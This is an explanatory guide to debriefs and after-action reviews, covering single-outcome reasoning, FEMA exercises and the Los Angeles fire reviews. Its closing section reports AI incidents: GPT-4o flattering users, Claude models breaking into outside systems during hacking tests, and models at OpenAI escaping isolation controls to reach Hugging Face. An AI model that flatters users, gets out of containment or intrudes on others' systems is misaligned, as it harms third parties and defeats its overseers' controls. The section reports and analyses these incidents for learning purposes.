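A simple calculation shows how much a team can conclude from one result. Suppose recruiting through a newsletter is either a good plan, which succeeds 70 percent of the time, or a poor one, which succeeds 40 percent of the time, and the team initially thinks the two are equally likely.

Imagine 100 teams using a good type of plan and 100 using a poor one. Thirty of the good plans will fail, and so will 60 of the poor ones. Of the 90 failures, 30 came from good plans, so after one failure the chance that the plan is good falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3. In terms of odds, the rule is:

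new odds that the plan is good = old odds × (chance of this result if good ÷ chance of this result if poor)

Each failure multiplies the odds that the plan is good by 0.30 ÷ 0.60, which halves them. Three failures in a row take the odds from 1:1 to 1:8, or a 1 in 9 chance. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.70 ÷ 0.40, or 1.75.

| Results so far | Chance that the plan is good | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
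|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 55% |
| One success | 64% | 59% |
| One failure | 33% | 50% |
| One failure and one success | 47% | 54% |
| Three failures | 11% | 43% |

The team should base its next decision on the last column. One failure makes the team much less confident in the plan, but lowers the chance of success next time by only five percentage points. If the best alternative has a 45 percent chance of success, the team should use the newsletter again. If the alternative has a 53 percent chance and costs the same, the team should switch, but it would still have no reason to call the original choice a mistake.

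A team that dropped every type of plan after one failure would reject 30 percent of the good ones on the first attempt and keep 40 percent of the poor ones. More attempts reduce these errors, but slowly. If the team tries each type of plan ten times and calls it good when at least six attempts succeed, it will still reject about 15 percent of the good ones and accept about 17 percent of the poor ones.

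Prior evidence also matters. If the team had started 90 percent sure the plan was good, because it had worked for many similar studies, one failure would lower its confidence only to 82 percent.

Real teams don't know these percentages, and there are more than two kinds of plan. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If three studies recruited through the same newsletter during the same postal strike, their failures would be weaker evidence than three independent failures. But the example is a useful check on a debrief in which one bad result has convinced everyone that an approach doesn't work. The same reasoning applies to funding decisions and legislative campaigns, where a team may have to wait years for a single result.

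### Can a team learn from a single case?

One result is weak evidence of whether a decision was good, so a skeptic could fairly object that most debriefs of unusual projects are just storytelling. The group starts with the outcome, picks out facts that lead up to it, and agrees on a lesson. Nothing in the meeting could prove the lesson wrong, and agreement makes everyone more confident in it.

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) distinguishes reliable learning, in which people in an organization come to share an interpretation of the past, from valid learning, in which the interpretation is correct. Debriefs are well suited to producing shared interpretations. A shared interpretation may help a team work together even if it is wrong, but the team's agreement isn't evidence that it is correct.

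They reply that organizations can learn from more than the final result of a rare event. An organization can collect more details about the event and consider several interpretations of it. It can also simulate experience by studying events that nearly happened and working through hypothetical ones.

The odds rule shows why details can help. Suppose the research team finds that hardly anyone who opened the newsletter clicked on its link, and that its records show this in 5 percent of good recruitment plans and 50 percent of poor ones. Starting from even odds, that detail would lower the chance that the plan is good to 1 in 11, a bigger change than three failures would produce. But the team needs records of its successes to know those percentages. Without those records it will have to guess, and because it already knows the result, it is likely to overestimate how much the detail reveals.

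Near misses, events that could easily have caused harm but didn't, are the most useful source of extra cases because they usually happen more often than disasters. March and colleagues note that a near miss can support opposite conclusions, since a pilot who narrowly avoids a collision has shown both that the danger is real and that pilots can avoid it. Near misses are also hard to spot. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* found that only 33 percent of the nurses surveyed recognized them correctly. A team should therefore agree on a few examples in advance, such as a study that reached its target only because one volunteer brought six friends.

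Narrow failures deserve the same attention. Levitt and March (1988) observe that organizations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either. Aiyer and colleagues cite research finding that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that it gave them almost no information. A study that recruits 59 volunteers against a target of 60 is much more like one that recruits 61 than one that recruits 20.

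*Storytelling and Scientific Understanding* (2024) also defends stories, as a way to explore what a hypothesis implies. One surprising case can show that a belief is wrong or incomplete, even though it can't show how often something happens. This is how the post reconciles learning from anomalies with the statistical rule that samples should be representative.

The objection therefore holds for lessons about what usually works, such as "newsletters recruit too slowly". It is much weaker for lessons about what can happen, such as a sign-up form breaking without anyone noticing, and for lessons about faults worth correcting whatever the result, because a single case can reveal either. *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, by March and colleagues, concedes that its methods guarantee neither valid knowledge nor better performance.

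### A procedure for the debrief

**The team needs to establish what it knew and expected.** This is easiest if it wrote down the options, its main reasons, and the probability of success when it made the decision. An estimate like "We think there is a 70 percent chance of getting 60 volunteers by March 31" is enough. If nobody did this, it helps to look for emails and drafts from the time before asking people what they remember. The team should also ask what else it could easily have found out, since a decision that was reasonable given what people knew may still have been careless if they skipped an easy check.

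**The team should judge the decision before discussing the result.** Late results make this easier. The research team can hold its debrief after sending out the newsletter but before the final count arrives, then meet again briefly when it does. If the whole team already knows the result, a colleague who doesn't can read the original reasoning and rate the decision. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* (Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues) uses ratings made without an outcome in much the same way, as a baseline for measuring bias. If no such colleague is available, the facilitator can at least begin by reading out the reasons for the decision. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing people's attention to decision-makers' intentions before they made their judgments reduced outcome bias.

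**Three checks help separate process from luck.** The first is to compare the result with the forecast. A team that gave itself a 70 percent chance of success should expect to fall short three times in ten, so one shortfall doesn't show that anything went wrong. The second is to have someone explain the opposite result using the same facts. If the monthly schedule would explain 70 sign-ups as well as it explains 41, it is a weak explanation. The third, for use after a success, is to ask what small change would have turned it into a failure.

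Reviewers should look at near misses by asking what almost went wrong, what almost went right, and who or what made the difference. They should record how close the result was as well as whether it met the target.

**Teams can pool similar cases** in a spreadsheet with one row per decision and columns for the type of plan, the forecast, the result and the suspected causes. It should include successes as well as failures. If a team has made ten forecasts at 70 percent and only three came true, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each really had a 70 percent chance and the cases were independent, three or fewer would come true only about one time in a hundred. Teams with few projects can pool smaller steps, such as individual recruitment emails, or share records with other teams that do similar work.

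**Label each lesson as a fix or a hypothesis.** A fix corrects a fault that the team can see in the record and would want to correct even if the project had succeeded. A hypothesis is a claim about what tends to work, and it needs a test. The research team's list might look like this:

| Lesson | Label | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The sign-up form didn't work on phones | Fix | Repair it and test it on two phones before the next launch |
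| Nobody checked the number of sign-ups until the last week | Fix | Check every Monday |
| Monthly newsletters recruit too slowly | Hypothesis | Record sign-ups per week for the next five studies, whatever method they use |
| One recruitment partner isn't enough | Hypothesis | Use two partners next time and count the volunteers from each |

Levitt and March describe how organizations turn their conclusions about the past into routines that guide what people do. Labeling a conclusion as a hypothesis makes it harder for a guess to become a permanent rule in this way, as may have happened when the telecom managers added new checks after every project. A team can still act on a hypothesis, especially if it is easy to try or if ignoring it could do serious harm, but the team should write down what result would change its mind and when it will revisit the hypothesis.

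## Hot washes, written reports and improvement plans in emergency management

US emergency managers follow a debrief with a written report and a list of assigned actions, because the people who need to change something after a wildfire or a chemical spill work for different agencies, and most of them weren't at the debrief. A team of six, by contrast, can often make a fix the same week it decides on one. The standard guidance is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), a manual from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for planning exercises and learning from them.

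The program is still in use. In June 2026 FEMA proposed renewing its three reporting forms. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) estimates that 253 state, local and tribal governments submit 471 responses a year and spend 14,458 hours on them, about 31 hours per response. Some FEMA grants require the paperwork, so a government may have a reason to file a report even if it plans no changes.

Emergency managers often shorten "after-action report" to AAR. A county that has "done an AAR" may therefore have published a document without holding the kind of discussion the Army calls an AAR.

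### One exercise, from the hot wash to the improvement plan

Several examples in FEMA's teaching materials involve hazardous spills, and they can be combined into one imaginary exercise. A chemical leaks in Central City. The ambulance crews don't get an equipment checklist for this kind of incident, so they bring too few protective suits and take longer to reach survivors. The organizations at the scene are also confused about who is responsible for what.

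Evaluation starts before the exercise, when planners write "capability targets", FEMA's version of performance standards. Each target specifies a task, its size and a time limit, for example containing leaks at two sites within an hour. Evaluators then watch the exercise with a guide that lists these targets.

The hot wash begins as soon as the exercise stops. In FEMA's course on exercises, each functional area, such as medical care, holds its own hot wash, led by the controller or evaluator who watched that area. Riecker's *Managing an Exercise Program* describes a version in which each area picks its top strengths and weaknesses, and then everyone meets. FEMA's *IS-45 Continuous Improvement Overview*, which also covers real emergencies, places the hot wash after the response ends but before the teams go home.

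In Central City, a paramedic might explain at the hot wash that her crew loaded its usual equipment because the dispatcher mentioned only breathing problems. An evaluator who saw the crew arrive without suits couldn't have known the reason. But the paramedic doesn't know that a fire engine two streets away was carrying spare suits. She may also not want to admit in front of her supervisor that she thought of calling the dispatcher back but didn't.

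Participants fill in feedback forms at about the same time. The forms can collect comments from people who said nothing in the hot wash, and participants may write things they wouldn't say aloud, especially if the forms are anonymous. FEMA warns that written answers vary in detail and that there is little chance to ask about them afterwards.

The controllers and evaluators then hold a separate debrief. Their script lists the events they fed into the exercise, the time of each and the responses they expected. They can therefore notice that nobody acted on a warning about the chemical, even if the players never received it and so couldn't report it missing. They can also compare sites and discover the spare suits. They can't explain why the players acted as they did, so they also need the notes from the hot wash.

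The evaluation team combines all this in the after-action report. FEMA tells evaluators to reconstruct who did what, when, where and how before they look for causes, much as participants do in an after-action review. Evaluators can also check earlier reports for the same problem, whereas participants in a hot wash have to rely on memory.

FEMA's course advises reporting an observation when several sources support it and it affected operations. This keeps one confident speaker from determining the findings, but it could also lead evaluators to discard a real danger that only one person saw. FEMA's *IS-45 Continuous Improvement Overview Course Terminology* has a separate category for problems that could cause deaths, injuries or the failure of the mission, and staff must take these to senior leaders immediately. Evaluators should do this even if only one person saw the problem, and look for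 confirmation afterwards.

| Stage | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hot wash | Participants' reasons, while they still remember them | Events elsewhere, and anything people won't say in front of the group |
| Feedback forms | The views of people who stayed quiet | Details that would take a follow-up question |
| Controllers' and evaluators' debrief | Differences between sites, and between the script and what happened | What participants knew and thought |
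| After-action report | Contradictions between sources, underlying causes, and problems that keep returning | Whether anyone has the time, money and authority to act |
| After-action meeting and improvement plan | Actions that nobody has agreed to carry out | Whether the actions will work |

### The four ratings

FEMA's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), the template for the report, has evaluators give each capability one of four ratings:

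| Rating | Did the work achieve the objective? | What else the evaluators saw |
|---|---|---|
| Performed without challenges | Yes | No harm to other activities, no added safety risk, and no breach of plans or laws |
| Performed with some challenges | Yes | The same, but with room to be more effective or efficient |
| Performed with major challenges | Yes | Harm to other activities, added risk to the public or emergency workers, or a breach of plans or laws |
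| Unable to be performed | No | The team did not carry out the targets and critical tasks in a way that achieved the objective |

The third rating helps guard against outcome bias. Suppose a paramedic in Central City runs into the contaminated area without a suit and reaches the survivors in time. The crew has achieved its objective but still gets "major challenges" because the paramedic took a risk that could have killed someone.

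The fourth rating is cruder. If the target is an hour, a crew that takes 61 minutes could get the same rating as one that takes three hours. The report should therefore give the actual time as well as the rating, so that a later reader can tell whether the crew is improving.

Grading can also work against the purpose of a debrief. FEMA reduces the problem by rating capabilities rather than individuals, and by telling evaluators not to attribute their observations to particular people. Evaluators also choose the ratings after the hot wash, so players can discuss their mistakes without arguing over a score. Even so, the head of an ambulance service may take a low rating of its capabilities personally.

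### From a finding to an assigned action

Under FEMA's template, report writers describe each problem without recommending a solution, and put the remedy in a separate improvement plan. It is easy to mistake a remedy for a problem. "Ambulance crews need more suits" is a proposed remedy, and probably the wrong one, since the crews didn't know they should bring suits. "Crews arrived with too few suits because nobody told them what the incident required" describes the problem and leads to a cheaper fix.

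Senior officials from the organizations involved, or people they choose, then review the draft. At the after-action meeting, participants agree on the findings and corrective actions, and on who will carry out each action and by when. The improvement plan lists each action with its responsible organization, contact person, start date and completion date.

FEMA wants corrective actions to be "SMART": specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Its own example looks SMART but is still weak. In it, Central City will hold a seminar to clear up confusion among the organizations that respond to hazardous spills. Planning should finish by September 1, and the organizers should identify whom to invite by September 15.

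The example has two dates, but neither is the date of the seminar. It names a city as the owner, not a person. It also includes no way to check whether the seminar worked, so Central City could hold it, mark the action complete and have the same confusion at the next spill.

FEMA's course lists five ways to track an action: counting completed units, following milestones, recording only the start and finish, watching costs, and measuring improved performance. The first four help a team manage the work and check whether it went to plan, but only the last shows whether anything got better.

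### A lesson written down is not yet a lesson learned

A lesson recorded in a report has been learned only when people act differently in the next emergency, including people who never read the report. For that to happen, somebody has to accept the proposed action, find the money, make the change, train everyone affected, and check that it works. If each of these five steps succeeded 80 percent of the time, only about a third of lessons would get through all of them.

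FEMA had trouble even getting lessons written down. *National Preparedness* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined FEMA's reviews of its own work. FEMA's policy required a review after every major disaster declared by the president. By January 2020, FEMA had completed reviews for 29 percent of the disasters since the start of 2017. Reviews for another 43 percent were pending or in progress, and for 27 percent FEMA either hadn't done a review or didn't know its status.

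FEMA had set no deadlines for these reviews. By contrast, it expected states to report within 90 days of an exercise funded by its main homeland security grants, and its own search and rescue teams to report within 30 days of returning. Each region had one or two people responsible for reviews, and new disasters often took staff away from the reviews. Officials chose which disasters to review by severity, but they had no common method for choosing. GAO also found that FEMA had no formal way to track corrective actions that regions had passed up to headquarters.

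The reviews could be useful when FEMA finished them. After its report on the 2017 hurricanes, the regional office responsible for Puerto Rico updated its response plans for the island.

GAO now lists all four of the report's recommendations as implemented. In January 2022 FEMA issued guidance on which reviews to prioritize, when to finish them and how to share them. In June 2022 it launched the Issue Resolution System, a database for recording problems and tracking the agency's response. GAO expects the database to let staff track and evaluate improvements "if fully utilized".

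That condition matters because GAO closed the recommendation once the system existed. Its update doesn't give a newer figure to compare with the 29 percent, or the share of recorded problems that FEMA has fixed. FEMA now has the guidance and database it lacked in 2020, but this doesn't show that it learns more from disasters. Staffing may also have become a bigger obstacle, since GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) found that FEMA had lost experienced employees because of staff cuts.

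### Los Angeles County after the January 2025 fires

The Eaton and Palisades fires burned about 37,000 acres over 24 days, killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 structures. Los Angeles County hired the consulting firm McChrystal Group to examine how the county had warned and evacuated people. The firm's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) is an after-action report, despite the word "review" in its title.

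The consultants found a series of weaknesses but "no single point of failure". The rules about who could issue evacuation warnings and orders were unclear and contradictory. The county's Office of Emergency Management had 37 full-time employees, and the Sheriff's Department had more than 900 vacancies. Departments used systems that didn't share information well. The county was also slow to set up a joint information center, where agencies agree on what to tell the public.

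It was useful to find these conditions because they would make trouble likely in any large fire. The consultants also said that their work was not an investigation and did not determine legal liability. That probably made it easier for staff to talk to them, but families who wanted to know who was responsible for a late warning would have to find out some other way.

The review also covered only the county's alerts and evacuations in the two fire areas from December 31, 2024 to January 23, 2025. Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* lists the other inquiries that followed, including a congressional report on alerts for the Kenneth fire, an investigation of the Eaton evacuation alerts by the consulting firm Citygate Associates, and a report on the Eaton fire itself. A second McChrystal review covered shelters, debris removal, people's return home and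 other parts of the recovery, and had 26 findings and 25 recommendations. The state's governor, auditor and attorney general opened their own inquiries.

Several inquiries also produce several lists of recommendations for the same few departments, and somebody has to reconcile them.

On September 30, 2025, the county's elected Board of Supervisors accepted the first review and directed the emergency office, the Sheriff's Department and the Fire Department to carry out the recommendations. They had to report after 60 days and then every 90 days until they finished, and each report had to include a timeline, any extra recommendations and any obstacles. The board also asked what the changes would cost and whether the emergency office should become more independent.

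This was a good start because the departments had to answer to a body that could give them money, and being asked about obstacles gave them a chance to report a delay before it became embarrassing.

The county's chief executive, Joseph Nicchitta, sent the first report, *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* (2025), 76 days after the board's vote. He advised against making the emergency office a separate department, because it would need its own administrative staff at a time when money was short. He proposed that the office report directly to the chief executive instead. Openly rejecting an idea and offering an alternative is much better than leaving it on a list with no intention of doing it.

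Nicchitta (2026), in *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*, updated the board on August 3, 2026. The two memos allow a comparison:

| Problem | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear authority over evacuations | Departments and county lawyers were reviewing an initial draft of a new evacuation plan | Department heads were reviewing the final proposed draft |
| Too few emergency managers | The office had 37 budgeted positions | The recommended 2026–27 budget added 44 positions, and the office was recruiting |
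| Emergency office too far from the chief executive | Nicchitta proposed a direct reporting line | The office had reported to him directly since March 1 |
| Sheriff's evacuation training | 14 patrol stations had completed it | Nine more stations had completed it, and the academy taught it to recruits |
| Slow start for the joint information center | The county had begun opening it with the emergency operations center | More than 80 county communicators had practiced together in July |
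| Separate dispatch systems | The Sheriff's Department was preparing a pilot, and Fire was developing a new system | The Sheriff's pilot was running at one station, and Fire expected its system in 2028 |

The county had therefore made real changes, but the countywide evacuation plan, which addresses the review's first finding, was still a draft 19 months after the fires. The Sheriff's Department had approved its own new evacuation procedures in October 2025, and the Fire Department had adopted a new policy. But the review had found that the departments' rules contradicted one another, and separate improvements can't fully solve that until the departments agree on a common plan.

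Nicchitta attached a tracker that breaks the recommendations into about 90 lines. Its status column has 16 entries marked "Completed", 46 marked "Ongoing", 27 with a period such as "9-18 months", and one with no timeline. A reader could say that 18 percent of the lines are complete, or that 69 percent are either complete or under way.

Neither figure is much evidence of how ready the county is for another fire. A footnote defines "ongoing" tasks as those with established programs that will continue to carry them out. That is reasonable for annual training, which should never end, but it leaves half the list without a deadline. Most items with a time period, such as "9-18 months", have no start date, so they don't have a definite deadline either.

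About a third of the lines list "ALL" as the responsible party, so if one of these stalls, the board can't tell from the tracker whom to ask. Most lines are also marked high priority, which makes it hard to tell which ones the departments should do first.

One of the completed actions is a good example of a fix. Whenever officials order an area to evacuate, the Fire Department now places the neighboring zones under an evacuation warning, so a commander facing a fast-moving fire doesn't have to decide separately whether to warn them. After the next fire, anyone can check whether the rule was followed by comparing the times of the orders and warnings.

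At the other extreme, the tracker includes advice that individuals and families should prepare an emergency plan. The advice is good, but no county department can complete this item, which the tracker assigns to "ALL" and lists as "ongoing".

The August memo covers activity in much more detail than results. The three departments took part in a full-scale exercise on April 29, 2026, with emergencies at several sites at once, and held an evacuation drill in the Topanga area that month. Staff had also used a new guide to the alert system in real incidents. These are the right kinds of test, but Nicchitta doesn't report how long it took to turn a commander's decision into a public alert, or whether that time had improved, so the board can't tell from the memo how well the county did.

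### Why the same lessons return

In *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2006), Amy Donahue and Robert Tuohy studied the lessons emergency responders draw from disasters and how they try to learn them. They found that responders identify lessons fairly easily, but the lessons tend to stay with the people who were there and then fade. The recurring problems were uncoordinated leadership, failed communications, weak planning, a shortage of resources and poor public relations.

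Nearly two decades later, McChrystal Group sorted its findings on Los Angeles into almost the same categories: authority and procedures, training and planning, resources, shared information systems, and public information. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2025) similarly reports that governments still struggle with large disasters almost 20 years after Congress passed reforms in response to Hurricane Katrina.

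This is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it seems. The categories are so broad that almost any problem in a disaster would fit one of them. "Communications" could cover incompatible radios in one fire and a power outage in another. After-action reports also concentrate on what is still wrong. If a county fixes its radios, its next report may not mention them, and someone who reads only the reports will miss the repair. A better test is whether the same specific fault returns after someone has marked it as fixed.

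Even so, some lessons will probably return, because a large disaster may not strike the same county again for many years, and by then many of the people who learned from the last one will have left. Unless they have changed a procedure, a piece of equipment or a training course, the county loses what they learned. This supports the Sheriff's decision to put evacuation training in the academy course.

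The people who write the reviews are often also needed for the next emergency, as GAO found at FEMA. Agencies therefore have the least time to act on lessons during their busiest periods, when the most lessons emerge.

Many fixes also depend on people outside the group that recommends them. The Los Angeles review called for emergency agencies to use a shared regional radio system. But according to Nicchitta, each agency has to choose to join, make its equipment compatible and subscribe, and some still use separate systems. The Sheriff's Department can encourage agencies to join and connect their radios with temporary links, but it can't carry out the recommendation alone.

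Finally, some actions take much longer than others. A department can print a checklist within weeks, whereas a new dispatch system takes years. The quick actions are worth doing, but an agency that counts every action equally can report rapid progress while its most serious weakness remains.

### Rules for follow-up

No study described here compares one way of tracking corrective actions with another, so the rules below are inferences from these cases. A small team could try them without much effort.

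Two or three actions are enough after an ordinary debrief. A review of a major disaster will need more, but its leaders can still pick the five that would matter most if the same thing happened next month. The rest can go on a separate list with a date for reconsidering them. If nearly everything is a high priority, people will choose for themselves what to do first, probably whatever is easiest.

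**Each action should have one owner.** The owner should be a person, not a department, and should agree to the job before the meeting ends. Other people can do most of the work, but the owner should track progress and ask for help when it stalls. If the owner lacks the money or authority to finish, the first action should be to get a decision from someone who has it.

**Each deadline should be a calendar date.** "By March 1" is better than "6-12 months". For a project that takes years, the team should set a date for the next visible step and decide what to do in the meantime. While it waits for its new dispatch system, the Los Angeles County Fire Department has added evacuation zones to the current one, so dispatchers can tell when a caller is in a zone and read out instructions.

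**Decide how to test the fix.** The test should be something the fix could fail. Attendance at a seminar is a poor test, because people can attend and remain confused. Here is how Central City might rewrite its improvement plan:

| Action | Owner | Date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers read an equipment checklist to every crew they send to a possible chemical leak | The dispatch manager | March 1 | In an unannounced drill by April 15, every crew arrives with enough suits |
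| The agencies agree in writing who is responsible for what at a chemical leak | The fire chief | April 1 | During the next exercise, an evaluator asks each agency's leader separately, and all give the same answer |

The tracker should show separately whether an action is in place and whether it has passed its test. If the crews still arrive without suits in April, the first action is in place but hasn't worked. The team should ask why before ordering more training. The dispatchers may not be reading the checklist, or the ambulances may have no room for the suits.

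**Each debrief should begin with the action list from the last one.** This can take five minutes. For each action, the group asks whether the owner did it, whether it worked, and whether it is still worth keeping. FEMA's course also lists checking earlier corrective actions as a goal of collecting information after an incident. If a problem has returned, either nobody carried out the earlier recommendation or it wasn't enough, so the group shouldn't simply write it again.

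One person should keep the list of actions between debriefs and regularly ask owners about their progress. FEMA calls this person the action plan manager, but in a small team it can be whoever already runs the weekly meeting. If an action misses its date twice, the owner should make it smaller, get more help or propose dropping it. The team should write down which option it chose and why, so that anyone who later has the same idea can see what happened to it.

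## Debriefing an AI safety research project or a model incident

Most of the reviews that AI safety teams publish are retrospectives that individuals write when their project closes, or reviews that AI companies release after a model has caused trouble. Teams don't publish routine debriefs of ordinary research, so outsiders can't tell how many teams hold them. Older figures from industry suggest that few do. *Post-Project Reviews in R&D*, a 2003 article, cites a survey in which 80 percent of research and development projects got no review after they finished. It adds that most projects that companies stop early never get an analysis of why they failed.

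### What three founders could have learned sooner

Coordinal Research was a start-up that tried to build a platform for automated AI safety research. A researcher would describe an experiment, and AI agents would run it and write a report. The founder began winding it down in early 2026, after about 18 months, and published a postmortem. One of its lessons came from the founder building the product for personal use and showing it to hardly anyone. In February 2026 a friend finally tried the app and couldn't work out the interface.

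A routine debrief could have caught this the previous summer. The team had run some workshops that didn't go very well, and had then failed to produce results for a research program's application, partly because the project kept growing. After either event, half an hour spent asking "Who outside the team has used this, and what happened?" would have shown that almost nobody had. The team could then have run the test with a friend about six months earlier than it did.

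The founder also regrets not working sooner on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The system's average score on it rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, for about $30,000 of computing. This regret is harder to assess because the founder now knows that the scores went up. The system's AI model dates from May 2025, so the work was possible by that summer. But a funder later turned down a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience, and better scores might not have changed that judgment.

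In another case, the organizer of a five-week program on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, and 298 people signed up. Only the organizer turned out to have the skills and time to write the feedback, and a colleague's custom reviewing software took several more days. The program began two weeks late, and about 15 people took part.

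In a debrief after the first ten applications, the organizer could have asked how long each one took and who else could do the work. At 15 minutes each, 298 applications take about 75 hours. The organizer now plans to promise feedback to only 50 people. A reader suggested the even simpler fix of starting on time and sending the feedback a month after the program ended. Either would help with the delay, but the delay may not explain most of the missing participants. Signing up is free, and many of the 298 might not have come anyway.

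The third project was a start-up that planned to automate office work with GPT-3, an early language model, and to collect data from its clients for alignment research. In spring 2022 it sold a preliminary project for $1,300 a month. The client was very satisfied, but the work didn't produce the data the founder wanted. The start-up closed about a year later, when the client chose an internal project instead, Microsoft was preparing a rival product, and the data looked unpromising.

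The first sale needed a debrief because it must have felt like a success, even though it brought none of the data the team had planned to get. The team could have asked what it would take for the next contract to provide data, and how soon they could find out. The founder later agreed with a reader that doing the client's work by hand at first might have tested demand sooner. The founder had put the chance of success at 20 percent in 2021, so the closure itself isn't evidence of a bad decision.

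These debriefs would have been useful after a workshop, a small batch of applications and a sale, with no need to wait for a disaster.

### What the laboratories' reviews asked, found and changed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished, and four days later it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had found the company's first explanation thin, but he compared this one to a good postmortem of a service outage.

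The review examines why the approval process missed the problem. The automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users had liked the update, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests before launch measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the good test results and user feedback, and it decided to launch the update.

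OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavior problems block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to announce small updates as well as big ones. Adding the sycophancy tests is a fix, because that gap was worth closing however the launch had gone, but it's still a hypothesis that giving testers' unease more weight would improve launch decisions. GPT-4o had received five major updates in a year, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about the ones that caused no trouble. If testers feel uneasy before every launch, their unease can't help the company decide which launches to block. OpenAI could find out by recording each tester's verdict before every launch and comparing it with what happens afterward.

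Anthropic's reviews in 2026 show how much a first explanation can change. On July 30, it reported that it had checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' real systems. The models were taking tests of their hacking ability in an environment that an outside partner had built. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehavior, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation.

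In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. The review examined why the models had acted as they did, whether training had contributed, whether newer models would do the same, and which monitors would have caught the behavior. It found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favored carrying on and were willing to risk harm to complete a task.

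The investigators had a better method than any available to an Army unit, which can't fight a battle again with one fact changed. They restarted models from chosen points in the record and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, behaved much the same when they made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This strongly suggests that it hadn't simply been misinformed.

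In the review, Anthropic also re-examined a training decision. Before releasing Mythos 5, the company had made two versions, one with some early training exercises meant to teach the model appropriate limits. Staff had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake caused by imperfect information.

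This admission is unusually useful because it separates what people knew from what they learned later. A follow-up experiment supports it. A version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Whether the choice was careless at the time depends on how easily the company could have run that experiment before the launch.

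The July search had also missed some relevant records. Staff found a fourth incident in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practical changes. The company paused its hacking tests until it had added monitoring that can stop a run. It asked outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to check that each challenge has a solution. Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may be false.

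It is too early to say whether these changes work. In a simulation of the worst incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. But Anthropic attributes the improvement in their reasoning to earlier, unrelated changes in training, so it can't be credited to the review.

### Debrief before restarting

A debrief can do the most good after a repair and before work restarts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models under test got around their isolation controls and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. One internal team had seen warning signs in late May. In early July, the same activity caused an outage, and the security team repaired the affected service. The leaders of that response didn't understand the significance of those warning signs.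 The company restarted its evaluations, and by July 8 the models had found new ways around the controls. An alert on July 19 led staff to discover the full extent of the problem.

In a short debrief before the restart, staff could have asked every team using the service whether it had seen anything similar. The answers might have connected the outage to the signs from May, but only if someone had thought to invite the right people. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

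METR had a similar but milder problem with its own systems. In May 2026, while under attack, it took down a public service. It restored the service a few days later without noticing a bug that could expose unpublished data. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR (2026) believes that no attacker used it. In an earlier incident, someone stole a key that gave access to publicly available AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

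METR treated both incidents as near misses. In its account of the stolen key, it asked why staff hadn't noticed, a question any research team could copy. Staff were used to heavy usage and false error messages. Not everyone could see on the dashboard that the provider was refusing requests. The credits were free, so no bill arrived and no spending limit applied. Each of these was something METR could change, and it has since added spending alerts where possible and cut down on false alarms.

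An incident as serious as the one at Hugging Face calls for more than a team debrief. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead such investigations or review them in depth. The researchers would need to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, which could take weeks or months. The team involved should still hold its own debrief within days.

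### When to debrief a research project, and who should come

A research team can choose its triggers when it writes the project plan. These are suggestions:

| Event | When to meet | Question to add |
|---|---|---|
| The team submits a paper | Before the reviewers reply | Which result would we least like someone to recheck? |
| A replication fails | Once a second person has confirmed the failure | What did we have to guess about the original method? |
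| An evaluation run ends | Before anyone writes up the scores | Did the test measure what we meant it to? |
| A model or tool launches | Within a week, and again after a month | Who had doubts beforehand, and what did we do about them? |
| The team abandons a direction | The same week | When did we first have the evidence that made us stop? |
| An incident or near miss occurs | Before restarting the work | Has anyone seen something like this before? |
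| The project is about to double in size | Before agreeing to the change | Would we start this larger project today? |

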